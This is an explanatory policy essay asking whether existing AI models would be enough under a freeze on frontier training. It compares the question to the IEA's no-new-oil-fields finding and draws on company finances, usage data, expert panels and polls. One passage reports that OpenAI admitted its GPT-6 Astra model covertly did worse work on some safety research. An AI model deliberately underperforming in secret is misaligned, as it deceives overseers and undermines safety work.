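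People also bring harder work to better models. Anthropic studied about 400,000 sessions with its coding tool, Claude Code, between October 2025 and April 2026. It estimated each task's value from freelance job postings and found that the typical task became about 25% more valuable over those seven months. Users may have become more skilled, but stronger models also came out during that period. If better models create some of the demand for AI, existing models can't be sufficient in the way that existing oil fields are, because they can meet current demand but not the demand that newer models would have created.

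### Medicine and biology without frontier models

Some of the best evidence of AI's benefits comes from systems that have little to do with frontier training. In January 2026, Gommers and colleagues reported in *The Lancet* on a randomised trial of breast cancer screening with about 106,000 Swedish women. Radiologists who used AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for pairs of radiologists without it, and raised no more false alarms. Cancers diagnosed between screenings were 12% less common in the AI group, though that difference could be due to chance. Interim results had also shown that AI cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

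The trial used Transpara, a specialised program for finding cancers in mammograms. The women enrolled between April 2021 and December 2022, almost all of them before OpenAI released ChatGPT. A ban on frontier training in 2022 would not have affected their screening. Hospitals that adopt such a program have to check that it still works when they buy new X-ray machines, and may need to retrain it, but they don't need a larger general-purpose model.

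AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, is also small by current standards. Jumper and colleagues (2021), in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*, trained it for about 11 days on 128 processor cores. Even if every core had run at its top speed of about 6 × 10^13 FLOP per second throughout, the total would have been

128 × (6 × 10^13) × 950,000 seconds ≈ 7 × 10^21 FLOP

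MIRI's draft treaty would allow a run of that size without approval.

Other products look specialised but often run on general models. A legal assistant built on Claude or GPT is usually a general model with instructions and a library of documents added, so much of its improvement depends on frontier training. A government that wanted to know what medicine or law would lose under a training limit would have to check which model each product uses.

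### The users who wanted GPT-4o back

Some users have resisted a newer model. In August 2025 OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5, then restored it for paying subscribers after they complained. When it announced the model's retirement, OpenAI (2026) said that some subscribers had wanted more time to move work such as creative brainstorming, and had preferred GPT-4o's conversational style. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) describes that style as people-pleasing and notes that some users had grown attached to the model. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, by which time only 0.1% of users chose it on any given day.

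That figure understates how many people preferred it, because only subscribers could choose it. If one user in twenty paid, for example, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of subscribers. Even so, the group was small, and many of them missed the model's manner. Developers could give a new model the same manner, so the episode is weak evidence that old models are good enough for difficult work.

Many users don't choose whether to move to a newer model. OpenAI moves business and university workspaces to its newest models automatically. Some older models remain available to them only for a limited transition, according to OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users*. OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, and its *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* dates the model's removal from ChatGPT to March 2026, four months later. Developers could still use it through OpenAI's API,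 which connects their programs to its models. How quickly ChatGPT's users move to new releases therefore reflects OpenAI's schedule more than users' needs.

These retirements also point to a gap in the proposed rule, which would let people use existing models but would not require companies to keep offering them. Companies would have less reason to retire a model if they had no successor to it, but anyone who relied on a closed model would still depend on its owner for access.

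### Cheap models and frontier models

OpenRouter's traffic is better evidence of what software developers freely choose, because they can use it to send requests to competing companies' models through a single service. Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025) studied 100 trillion tokens of this traffic in *State of AI*. From their data, the venture capital firm a16z describes a pattern in which a model's early users can stay with it longer than later users do. a16z's explanation, in *The Cinderella Glass Slipper Effect*, is that the early users had a need that the new model met, so they had little reason to leave. Many later users were only experimenting, and moved on to the next release.

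If this is right, once a model can do a task well, that task may need only upkeep. But those early users could find a model that suited them only after somebody trained it, and people whose needs no model yet meets are still waiting for one.

The investor Tomasz Tunguz calculates that 84% of OpenRouter's tokens go to models below the state of the art. In *Honestly, Who Buys SOTA?*, he writes that the six models that carry most of the traffic deliver about 77% of frontier performance at 2.5% of the price of Claude Fable 5. Two calculations weaken this apparently strong evidence that people can do without frontier models.

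Cheap models are not necessarily old ones. Tunguz also finds that the best models are two-thirds better than those of November 2025. If both figures use the same scale, the popular cheap models score

0.77 × 1.67 ≈ 1.28

times as high as the best models did in that month. If developers had stopped improving models then, people who never pay for the frontier would have lost out too.

Token counts also hide where the money goes. Suppose every frontier token costs as much as one from Fable 5, and every other token costs 2.5% of that. The frontier's share of spending is then

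16 / (16 + 84 × 0.025) ≈ 0.88

or 88% of the money for 16% of the tokens. Real prices vary more than this, and OpenRouter attracts customers who like to switch. Still, it is quite possible for most use to need no frontier model while most revenue depends on one.

### What a freeze in 2025 would have forgone

Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, gave AI agents 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay, including product designs, animations and data analysis. An agent succeeded if its work was at least as good as the freelancer's. In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reports scores of 41.3% for Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

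In October 2025, existing AI systems failed at 39 out of 40 of these projects, so they were not sufficient for freelance work. A freeze on training new frontier models that month would have kept AI from doing nearly two-fifths of the projects, minus any that the old models could have done with better tools.

Freelancers had completed every project in the test, however, so the work would still have been done. Clients would have lost the chance to get similar work more cheaply or sooner, and freelancers would have kept the income. Whether that is a loss depends partly on whose income is counted. Fable 5.2 still fails on 58.7% of the projects, so a freeze today would again mean giving up some work that later models could have done.

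### What developers spend on training

In October 2026, Anthropic filed a public prospectus for an initial public offering. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) reports revenue of $16.3 billion for the first half of the year and compute and infrastructure expenses of $8.9 billion. The net loss was $80.7 billion, of which Nusca (2026), in *What Anthropic's IPO prospectus reveals*, attributes $72.4 billion to an accounting charge on notes that had become more valuable. The operating loss was $693 million.

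The compute figure does not separate training from inference, but an older estimate for OpenAI does. Epoch AI's *Most of OpenAI's 2024 compute went to experiments* (2025) estimates that the company spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024. About $2 billion, or 29%, went to running models for users, and the other $5 billion went to research and training. The final training runs of released models accounted for a minority of that $5 billion.

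Anthropic's share may be similar. Palazzolo cites an 85% margin in *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*. If this is the share of revenue left after the cost of serving customers, and it held for the whole half-year, serving them cost about $2.4 billion, or 27% of the compute bill.

A ban on large training runs would not automatically save the rest, because many experiments are small enough to stay legal. A company would save most of it only if it gave up developing new models.

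### Whether existing models could support the business

Suppose Anthropic had stopped all other uses of compute and kept its customers. Its operating profit would have been

P = R − sC − O

where R is revenue, C the compute bill, s the share of compute that serves customers and O all other operating costs. For the first half of 2026, R was $16.3 billion, C was $8.9 billion and O works out at about $8.0 billion.

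| Share of compute that serves customers | Half-year operating profit | Price cut that would erase the profit |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | $5.6 billion | 34% |
| 50% | $3.8 billion | 23% |
| 70% | $2.0 billion | 12% |

The company would have made money in every case, and could have cut O further by employing fewer researchers. Its existing models could therefore have supported the business at close to current prices, provided it could stop paying for compute it no longer needed.

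Premium prices might not last. Fried describes buying Anthropic's shares as a bet that the company can keep delivering models good enough to justify those prices while cheaper models improve. One chief executive told Axios that the risk of businesses switching to cheaper models was "existential". Anthropic's revenue growth slowed from about 150% between the first and second quarters of 2026 to 45% between the second and third. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) links the slowdown partly to several unpopular Claude models and the strength of OpenAI's Astra.

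But customers who were disappointed with Claude could go to a rival with a better new model. If a limit applied to every developer, no rival could release a stronger one, so a company's need to keep up with its competitors is not evidence that its customers need better models. As Mowshowitz reads the prospectus, using AI to build better AI is the core of Anthropic's business plan, and the company warns that it will lose to its rivals if it fails at this. A limit on everyone would remove much of that threat. But if smaller training runs stayed legal, as in MIRI's draft, cheap new models would gradually catch up with the existing frontier models and push prices down.

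### Who would bear the loss

Anthropic's computing contracts are a bigger problem than its running costs. Fried reports that the company has committed to about $637 billion of computing over the coming years and owes minimum payments however much it uses, while many of its customers pay by usage and can leave. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, warns that these commitments would squeeze margins if demand slowed. The Korea Times' *Anthropic's IPO prospectus shows sweeping AI vision, surging costs* (2026) adds that two customers provided nearly a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in 2025.

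The commitments make sense only if the company expects to grow a great deal. It spent nearly $10 billion on compute in the third quarter of 2026, and its spending has been growing about fourfold a year, according to Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. At the third quarter's rate, it would take

637 / 40 ≈ 16 years

to use what it has agreed to buy. Its cash, about $134 billion, would cover a fifth of the bill. Some of the burden is avoidable. Either side can cancel the contract with SpaceX, worth up to $120.5 billion through 2029, at 90 days' notice. Anthropic could also use spare chips to serve more customers, if it could find enough of them.

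Shareholders would probably lose the most. The Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* that Anthropic was worth roughly $1.75 trillion at the end of its first day of trading, 19 November. That is 26 times its annualized third-quarter revenue, a price that investors pay for growth. Shareholders would also have limited power to resist if the founders accepted a limit. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the founders' company has 50.1% of the votes on most matters that go to shareholders, and the law requires Anthropic, as a public benefit corporation, to balance profit against a stated public benefit.

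If Anthropic could not pay, part of the loss would fall on its suppliers. Amazon, Google and Microsoft invest in Anthropic, sell it computing and run the marketplaces that brought in nearly half of its revenue in the first half of 2026. They also have other businesses, so they are less exposed than specialised data centre companies. Even without a ban, shares in CoreWeave, Nebius and IREN fell by more than 30% in October 2026 as investors compared spending on AI infrastructure with revenue.

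Based on its 2025 accounts, OpenAI would have found a halt in training harder to survive. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* cites press reports of $13.07 billion in revenue against $34 billion in costs. OpenAI would have had to cut its costs by more than 60% to break even, and stopping training might not have saved that much. Nearly half of those costs were payments to Microsoft.

A government that imposed a limit would therefore have to expect at least some bankruptcies or renegotiated contracts. It could compensate the companies, or phase the limit in as contracts expired, but a phase-in would allow more training in the meantime. A bankrupt company's existing models would remain usable, because another company could buy the weights and serve customers without taking on the debts.

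### Existing models as AI researchers

Developers use their existing models to help build the next ones, so an exemption for existing use is not neutral. OpenAI estimates how often its agents complete research tasks without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the figures, with tasks grouped by how long a person would need:

| Length of task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
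|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success also varied by type of work, from 25% for writing the code that serves models to 79% for monitoring training runs. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) puts the median researcher's use of AI at $2,400 a day at list prices. A rule that treated all inference as existing use would exempt this work too.

Anthropic reports faster growth on a different measure, the share of its research and development led by Claude. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, it estimated that Claude led 26% of this work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate rests on ratings by Anthropic's own models. Models have also improved at a narrower skill, reproducing the results of a published paper from its code and data. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that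 models succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 on CORE-Bench, an outside test of this skill, and that the test was too easy for them 15 months later.

A simple calculation shows what this could mean for a training limit. If Claude does 26% of the work at no cost in staff time, and people do the rest at their usual speed, research proceeds

1 / (1 − 0.26) ≈ 1.35

times as fast. Suppose that methods would otherwise improve threefold a year and that progress speeds up in proportion. A training run of 10^24 FLOP would then match GPT-6 Astra after about 4.7 years, instead of 6.3. The real effect could be smaller, because people have to check Claude's work and experiments still need chips. It could also be larger if agents take over more of the work.

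A freeze would also help with this problem by stopping newer models from raising these success rates further. But the agents that developers already have could still spend years searching for better methods.

Customers can also use existing models to train competing ones. Fried reports that 5% to 7% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers who broke its rules, and some outside experts think much of that was from distillation. Anthropic already forbids this and still earned money from it, which suggests that a government ban on AI research by existing models could be hard to enforce. Inspectors could watch a developer's own laboratory fairly closely, but among ordinary customers they would have to distinguish a programmer repairing a bank's software from one improving a training program, and the requests might look much the same.

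### What existing AI is enough for

Whether existing models are enough depends on the use, so a government would need to judge each use separately. The judgements below assume that people can keep using and updating every model in public use in December 2026.

| Use | What it would need after a freeze | What people would forgo |
|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer screening | Checks and occasional retraining of the specialised system | Little |
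| Search, drafting and simple questions | Current documents and repairs to safeguards | Fewer errors and lower prices |
| Programming and freelance projects | Upkeep and better tools around the model | Much of the work that models still fail at |
| AI research | Nothing more, unless governments restrict it | Faster research, which the limit is meant to prevent |
| Discoveries beyond any current model | A new model, or more time for human researchers | Unknown and possibly very large |

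Usage data can't settle the last row, because nobody has used or paid for a model that doesn't exist. Anthropic's founders promise investors an "age of miracles", and part of the company's valuation reflects that hope. They may be right, and if so, a long freeze could lead to deaths that a new treatment would have prevented. In the IEA's scenario, electric cars and heat pumps replace much of the oil left in the ground. But if only a stronger model could make a discovery soon, the substitute is human research using existing AI, which might take decades longer.

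## What expert panels and opinion polls could add to a line's authority

Governments won't act on a judgement about what existing AI is enough for unless they trust whoever makes it. BP, Shell and Equinor had all published scenarios for cutting emissions to net zero or close to it before the IEA did, and a month after the IEA's plan came out, BP's chief executive called it "a scenario on a piece of paper". But ministers don't usually argue with modelling exercises, and E&E News reported that June that ministers from Australia, Norway and Japan had publicly objected to this one. The American senator Joe Manchin announced that the IEA's director, Fatih Birol, had made clear by phone that the plan was not a call to end fossil fuels.

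### Why the IEA's word counted

By the IEA's own account, 17 industrialised countries founded it in 1974 to secure their oil supplies, after an embargo by major producers had shown how much these countries depended on imports. Its members can release emergency oil stocks together, which they did five times between 1991 and 2022.

Climate campaigners therefore saw the agency as a friend of the oil industry. In March 2021 the campaign group Avaaz took out a full-page newspaper advertisement accusing the IEA of scoring goals for fossil fuels, as a columnist in the South China Morning Post recalled. When the no-new-fields finding appeared two months later, Dave Jones, an analyst at the climate think tank Ember, called it "truly a knife in the fossil fuel industry", as quoted by the law firm Slaughter and May.

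A finding is more persuasive when it goes against its author's expected sympathies, and Bayes' rule shows by how much. Suppose a reader gives the finding a one-in-four chance of being right, which is odds of 1 to 3. The reader thinks an agency friendly to oil would publish it 60% of the time if it were right and 5% of the time if it were wrong. The new odds are

(1/3) × (0.60 / 0.05) = 4

or an 80% chance. If the reader thinks a campaign group would publish the same finding 95% of the time if it were right and 60% if it were wrong, the odds are

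(1/3) × (0.95 / 0.60) ≈ 0.53

or about 35%. The figures are invented, but they show why campaigners who had reached much the same conclusion in 2016 gained so much from the IEA's agreement.

The finding was less surprising than Jones's remark suggests. Birol had been steering the agency towards clean energy since 2015, and Britain had helped commission the plan. According to a document from the US Senate Energy and Natural Resources Committee, environmental groups had urged the IEA towards net zero and away from its security mission. A reader who believes that would use a much higher figure than 5% and learn much less from the finding.

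The IEA also had data that both sides already used. It collects figures from more than 180 countries and has published a monthly oil report since 1983. Energy companies that had cited its earlier scenarios could not easily dismiss the agency when its conclusions changed. A strategist at the French utility Engie told E&E News that the company would have made its net zero pledge anyway, but that the IEA's findings "give us that cover".

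### The pressure since 2025

In July 2025 Chris Wright, the US energy secretary, called the International Energy Agency's forecast of a peak in fossil fuel use "total nonsense" and said the United States would either reform the agency or leave it. That November, the agency's annual *World Energy Outlook* brought back the Current Policies Scenario, which it had dropped in 2020. This scenario assumes that governments adopt no new energy or climate policies, even those they have already announced. The Irish Times' *Oil and gas demand to rise for 25 years* reports that oil demand under this scenario grows from 100 million barrels a day in 2024 to 113 million in 2050.

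The IEA denied acting because of American pressure and said it had discussed its approach with all its members. Evans attributes the scenario's return to heavy US pressure. The two accounts are compatible, since one of the members the IEA consulted was threatening to leave. The revived scenario came first in the *Outlook*, and the NZE scenario got fewer mentions per page than in earlier editions. But the agency did not retract its finding. Beer (2025), in *IEA Puts ‘Poison on the Menu’ But Maintains Net-Zero Scenario*, reports that the agency told a briefing that the NZE scenario still included no new investment in long-term oil and gas projects.

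Wright then objected to the NZE scenario itself, saying in February 2026, "We don't need a net-zero scenario, that's ridiculous" (Le Gentil and Camut, *US threatens to quit International Energy Agency*, 2026). Two days later he gave the agency about a year to move away from net zero. Business Standard's *US gives IEA one-year deadline to drop net zero focus* (2026) puts American dues at about $6 million of a $22 million budget, or 27%, though other reports range from 14% to 40%. European ministers played down the threat to leave, but Wright repeated it in September (OE Digital, *US Threatens to Leave IEA Unless Agency Reforms on Climate Issues*, 2026). The agency published the NZE scenario again in November.

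The IEA has critics on the other side too. OPEC accused it of "U-turning" on the need for investment, according to Dareen, and an analyst at the campaign group Reclaim Finance complained that the agency no longer offered a credible scenario for limiting warming. The IEA kept the NZE scenario despite the American threat, which is good evidence of its independence, but this will not persuade an administration that considers the scenario ridiculous.

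The Hormuz crisis has brought the IEA back to the task it was founded for. Xinhua's *Hormuz crisis reshapes global energy outlook, accelerates electrification* (2026) reports that more than four billion people live in countries that rely on the strait for over 30% of their oil. PBS NewsHour's *Iran war has permanently reshaped energy priorities, IEA report says* (2026) quotes the IEA as expecting the war to "leave lasting marks" on energy. Countries now want to produce energy at home. That could mean solar panels, but a minister can also cite the crisis to justify licensing a new oil field. Since February, 25 countries have announced policies to promote electrification, and Evans notes that the new *Outlook* includes a case in which the response to the crisis makes oil and gas use fall faster.

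### Who could do the same job for AI

Several bodies already publish evidence on frontier AI that governments use.

| Body | Who set it up | What it can see | Latest output |
|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report | Governments at the 2023 Bletchley summit | Mainly published research | February 2026 edition |
| UN scientific panel on AI | UN General Assembly, 2025 | Mainly published research | Preliminary report, July 2026 |
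| UK AI Security Institute | British government | Models that developers share, some of them unreleased | Report on monitoring, December 2026 |
| Epoch AI | Independent researchers | Public data, its own tests and estimates | Capability scores, November 2026 |
| METR | Independent researchers | Models and records that developers share | Review of Anthropic's risk report, October 2026 |

None of the expert panels appears to have proposed a limit on training or found that existing AI is enough. The two international panels avoid telling governments what to do. More than 100 experts contributed to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and 29 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD each nominated an adviser. The experts had full control over the content but made no specific policy recommendations. Yoshua Bengio, who chaired the work, said in Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* that the next step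 was up to policymakers.

The UN panel has 40 members from every region, who serve in a personal capacity, and its first full report is due in 2027 (United Nations, 2026). UN News (2026) describes the panel's role as scientific, not regulatory. The members call their work "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive" in the *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (United Nations, 2026).

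Under that rule, either panel could still publish a sufficiency finding. In its sentence on new fields, the IEA described a scenario without telling anyone what to do. A panel could likewise list which needs existing models would meet if developers stopped training larger ones.

Sceptics might still question the panels' neutrality. Bengio signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause and now co-chairs the UN panel and chairs the Safety Report. At least three other people, Teresa Ludermir, Balaraman Ravindran and Bernhard Schölkopf, worked on both. A finding in favour of a limit would therefore surprise people less than the IEA's did, and the same finding from both panels would not count as two independent confirmations. The UN panel's geographical range makes its neutrality easier to defend, since its members include Americans, Chinese and a Russian.

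Getting data is a bigger problem. The UN panel writes that government experts mostly see the test results that developers choose to share, and that the companies largely design the safety tests for their own models. It contrasts this with medicines and aircraft, which outsiders have to assess. The British institute and METR get closer to the models, but they depend on the companies' cooperation. Epoch AI needs less cooperation because it works largely from public information. But critics questioned its independence in early 2025 when they learned that OpenAI had paid for its FrontierMath test and had access to most of the problems.

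Government institutes also answer to ministers. In 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and the Trump administration turned the American one into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Neither change means the staff's tests are wrong. But if an institute found that the world needed no larger models, a government that disagreed could replace the institute's leaders or change its task.

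The closest match for the IEA would be an agency set up by countries that use AI but do not build frontier models, though no such agency exists yet. The UN panel observes that most countries depend on AI systems they cannot build, inspect or fully adapt. The IEA's founders depended on imported oil in a similar way. People would expect such an agency to want more and better AI for its members, so they would take notice if it concluded that the existing models were enough. But it would struggle to get data without help from the United States, which has 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest known AI clusters.

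### Companies as authors of a line

Private companies made 91% of the notable AI models released in 2025, by the UN panel's count. They know their models' abilities before anyone else does, and some already hold back models that exceed their own risk thresholds, which outsiders do not check.

Companies have asked for limits on themselves since at least 2023. In May of that year, Sam Altman asked the US Senate to license powerful models, and OpenAI proposed an international body and an agreed limit on how much frontier capability could grow each year. The Decoder's *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"* reports that in 2026 Altman and OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki proposed an international organisation that could slow frontier development when necessary. Their post also listed building an automated AI researcher among OpenAI's goals. Anthropic had called for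 the option of a pause a few days earlier. The companies later made more detailed proposals. Dario Amodei suggested a compulsory wait between generations, and OpenAI suggested a limit based on perplexity.

Axios reported that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", the term for an industry shaping regulation to serve itself. The suspicion is reasonable, because large companies can pay for audits and risk assessments that would strain a small rival. It would apply even more to a cap below the frontier, which would protect the best existing models from new rivals for years.

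There are good replies to Sacks's charge. Investors value Anthropic largely for models it has not built yet, so a freeze would cost its shareholders a great deal. People with no model to sell, such as MIRI's researchers, want much stricter limits than Amodei does. A company can also be right about a danger and profit from the remedy. But the charge is a good reason not to let the companies choose the number.

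Companies are more believable when they disclose something that hurts them, as OpenAI did when it admitted that its GPT-6 Astra model had covertly done worse work on some safety research. If a leading developer said that most of its customers could manage for ten years with today's models, that would be stronger evidence that those models are sufficient than anything a campaign group could write. No developer seems to have said this, and none has much reason to, because each has a new model to sell every few months.

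### What people tell pollsters

Polls can show whether people would accept a line, though not whether it is safe. Several surveys published in 2025 included questions close to this one. Gallup ran one with the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank on technology and security, and YouGov ran another for ControlAI, which campaigns against superintelligence. The Future of Life Institute, the Pew Research Center and the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, published the others.

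| Survey | Sample | Position | Share who took it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup | Over 3,000 US adults | Keep rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI develops more slowly | 80% |
| Future of Life Institute | 2,000 US adults | Build no superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or never build it | 64% |
| YouGov for ControlAI | 2,344 British adults | Ban the development of AI smarter than humans | 60% |
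| Pew | 5,023 US adults | Willing to let AI help at least a little with daily activities | 73% |
| AAAI | 475 respondents, mostly academics | Opposed to halting research on human-level general AI until it can be fully controlled | 70% |

Support falls from 80% when the question is about slower progress to 60% when it is about a ban. Differences between the countries and samples may explain some of that drop, but the wording surely matters. Gallup's respondents chose between keeping safety rules and developing AI as fast as possible, and only 9% chose speed. The Future of Life Institute's 64% combines people who would build superhuman AI once it was safe with people who never want it. The words "superhuman" and "smarter than humans" also suggest a threat, whereas a line at 10^24 FLOP would stop many models that are neither. Two of the sponsors campaign for limits, which is a reason to read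 the questions closely but doesn't invalidate the results.

The researchers in the AAAI survey seem to disagree with the public, but they were asked about research, which many of them do for a living, while the public was asked about building a product. Experts also expect AI to do more good. In another Pew study, 56% of 1,013 AI experts thought it would have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of 5,410 members of the public.

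None of the questions in the table offers the bargain that the line would involve, which is to keep today's AI and stop building more powerful models. Pew's question about daily help and the Future of Life Institute's question about superhuman AI cover the two halves separately. If both results hold for American adults in general, the share who are willing to use AI and also want superhuman AI to wait is at least

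73 + 64 − 100 = 37%

and at most 64%. The line might therefore have a comfortable majority or fall well short of one.

A pollster could test fairly cheaply how firm public support is by asking 2,000 people whether they favor halting new frontier training while allowing the use of existing AI. Half would first hear that a halt might delay new medical treatments, and the other half that more powerful models might escape human control. With 1,000 people in each group, a difference of more than about four percentage points would probably not be chance. If support was 70% in the group that heard about loss of control but 40% in the group that heard about medical treatments, a government would know that its majority was fragile.

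Even an overwhelming majority of the public or of experts would not show where danger begins. Most people have no way to tell whether a model trained with 10^25 FLOP is riskier than one trained with 10^24, and specialists have been poor judges of how fast AI advances. In the AAAI survey, conducted before the models of 2026 existed, 76% of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce human-level general AI. The UN panel notes that AI reached the gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad much earlier than many experts had predicted.

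### What a sufficiency scenario would need

An AI equivalent of the NZE scenario would have to start from a goal, such as a maximum acceptable chance of catastrophe, but nobody can convert such a figure into a permitted level of ability. Modellers could instead assume that no one trains a larger model after a certain date and work out what people would lose. That would answer the question about sufficiency but not the one about safety.

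They would then need to estimate demand, use by use. For each use, let N be the number of tasks people want done in a year, f the share that existing models can do with upkeep, and c the compute each task takes. If K is the computing capacity available for inference, the world has enough chips when

Σ f N c ≤ K

with the sum taken over all uses. Existing AI is sufficient if, in addition, people or specialised systems can do the remaining (1 − f)N tasks, or society can do without them.

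Freelance work shows how much depends on f, the share of work that existing models can do. Suppose clients want 1,000 projects a year like those in the Remote Labor Index. Claude Fable 5.2 can do 41.3% of them, which leaves 587 for people. If demand grows by 10% a year for five years, clients will want about 1,611 projects. With f unchanged, people would have to do 945 of them. To keep that number at 587, existing models would have to do 64% of the projects, and all of the improvement would have to come from better tools and permitted updates. Researchers could test whether that is realistic.

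The value of f also varies between places. People speak more than 7,000 languages, and the UN panel finds that AI developers serve only a small fraction of them well. A model that is good enough for a programmer in California may be nearly useless to a nurse whose patients speak a language it can barely process. In India, AI has helped to screen more than 600,000 people for diabetic eye disease, and this prevented blindness because a care network was already there to treat those who had it. A scenario would therefore have to include clinics and training as well as models, just as the NZE scenario includes power grids and heat pumps.

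The modellers would also have to make assumptions about how fast methods improve, how much research existing models do and how many countries obey the limit. They would be wise to publish several scenarios side by side, as the IEA does, because a single set of assumptions would be easy to attack.

Nobody seems to have attempted this. The closest work is probably GATE, a model that Epoch AI published in 2025. It links investment in computing to the share of tasks that AI can do, and then to economic growth. A researcher could use it to hold training compute constant and see what happens to output. But GATE treats tasks in the abstract, so it could not show whether hospitals or software firms would manage under that limit.

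Developers hold most of the usage records that a detailed scenario would need. The UN panel notes that developers have no common standard for analysing those records while protecting users' privacy. Until they agree on one, or governments impose one, outside modellers will have to estimate demand from surveys, public traffic data and whatever developers choose to release.
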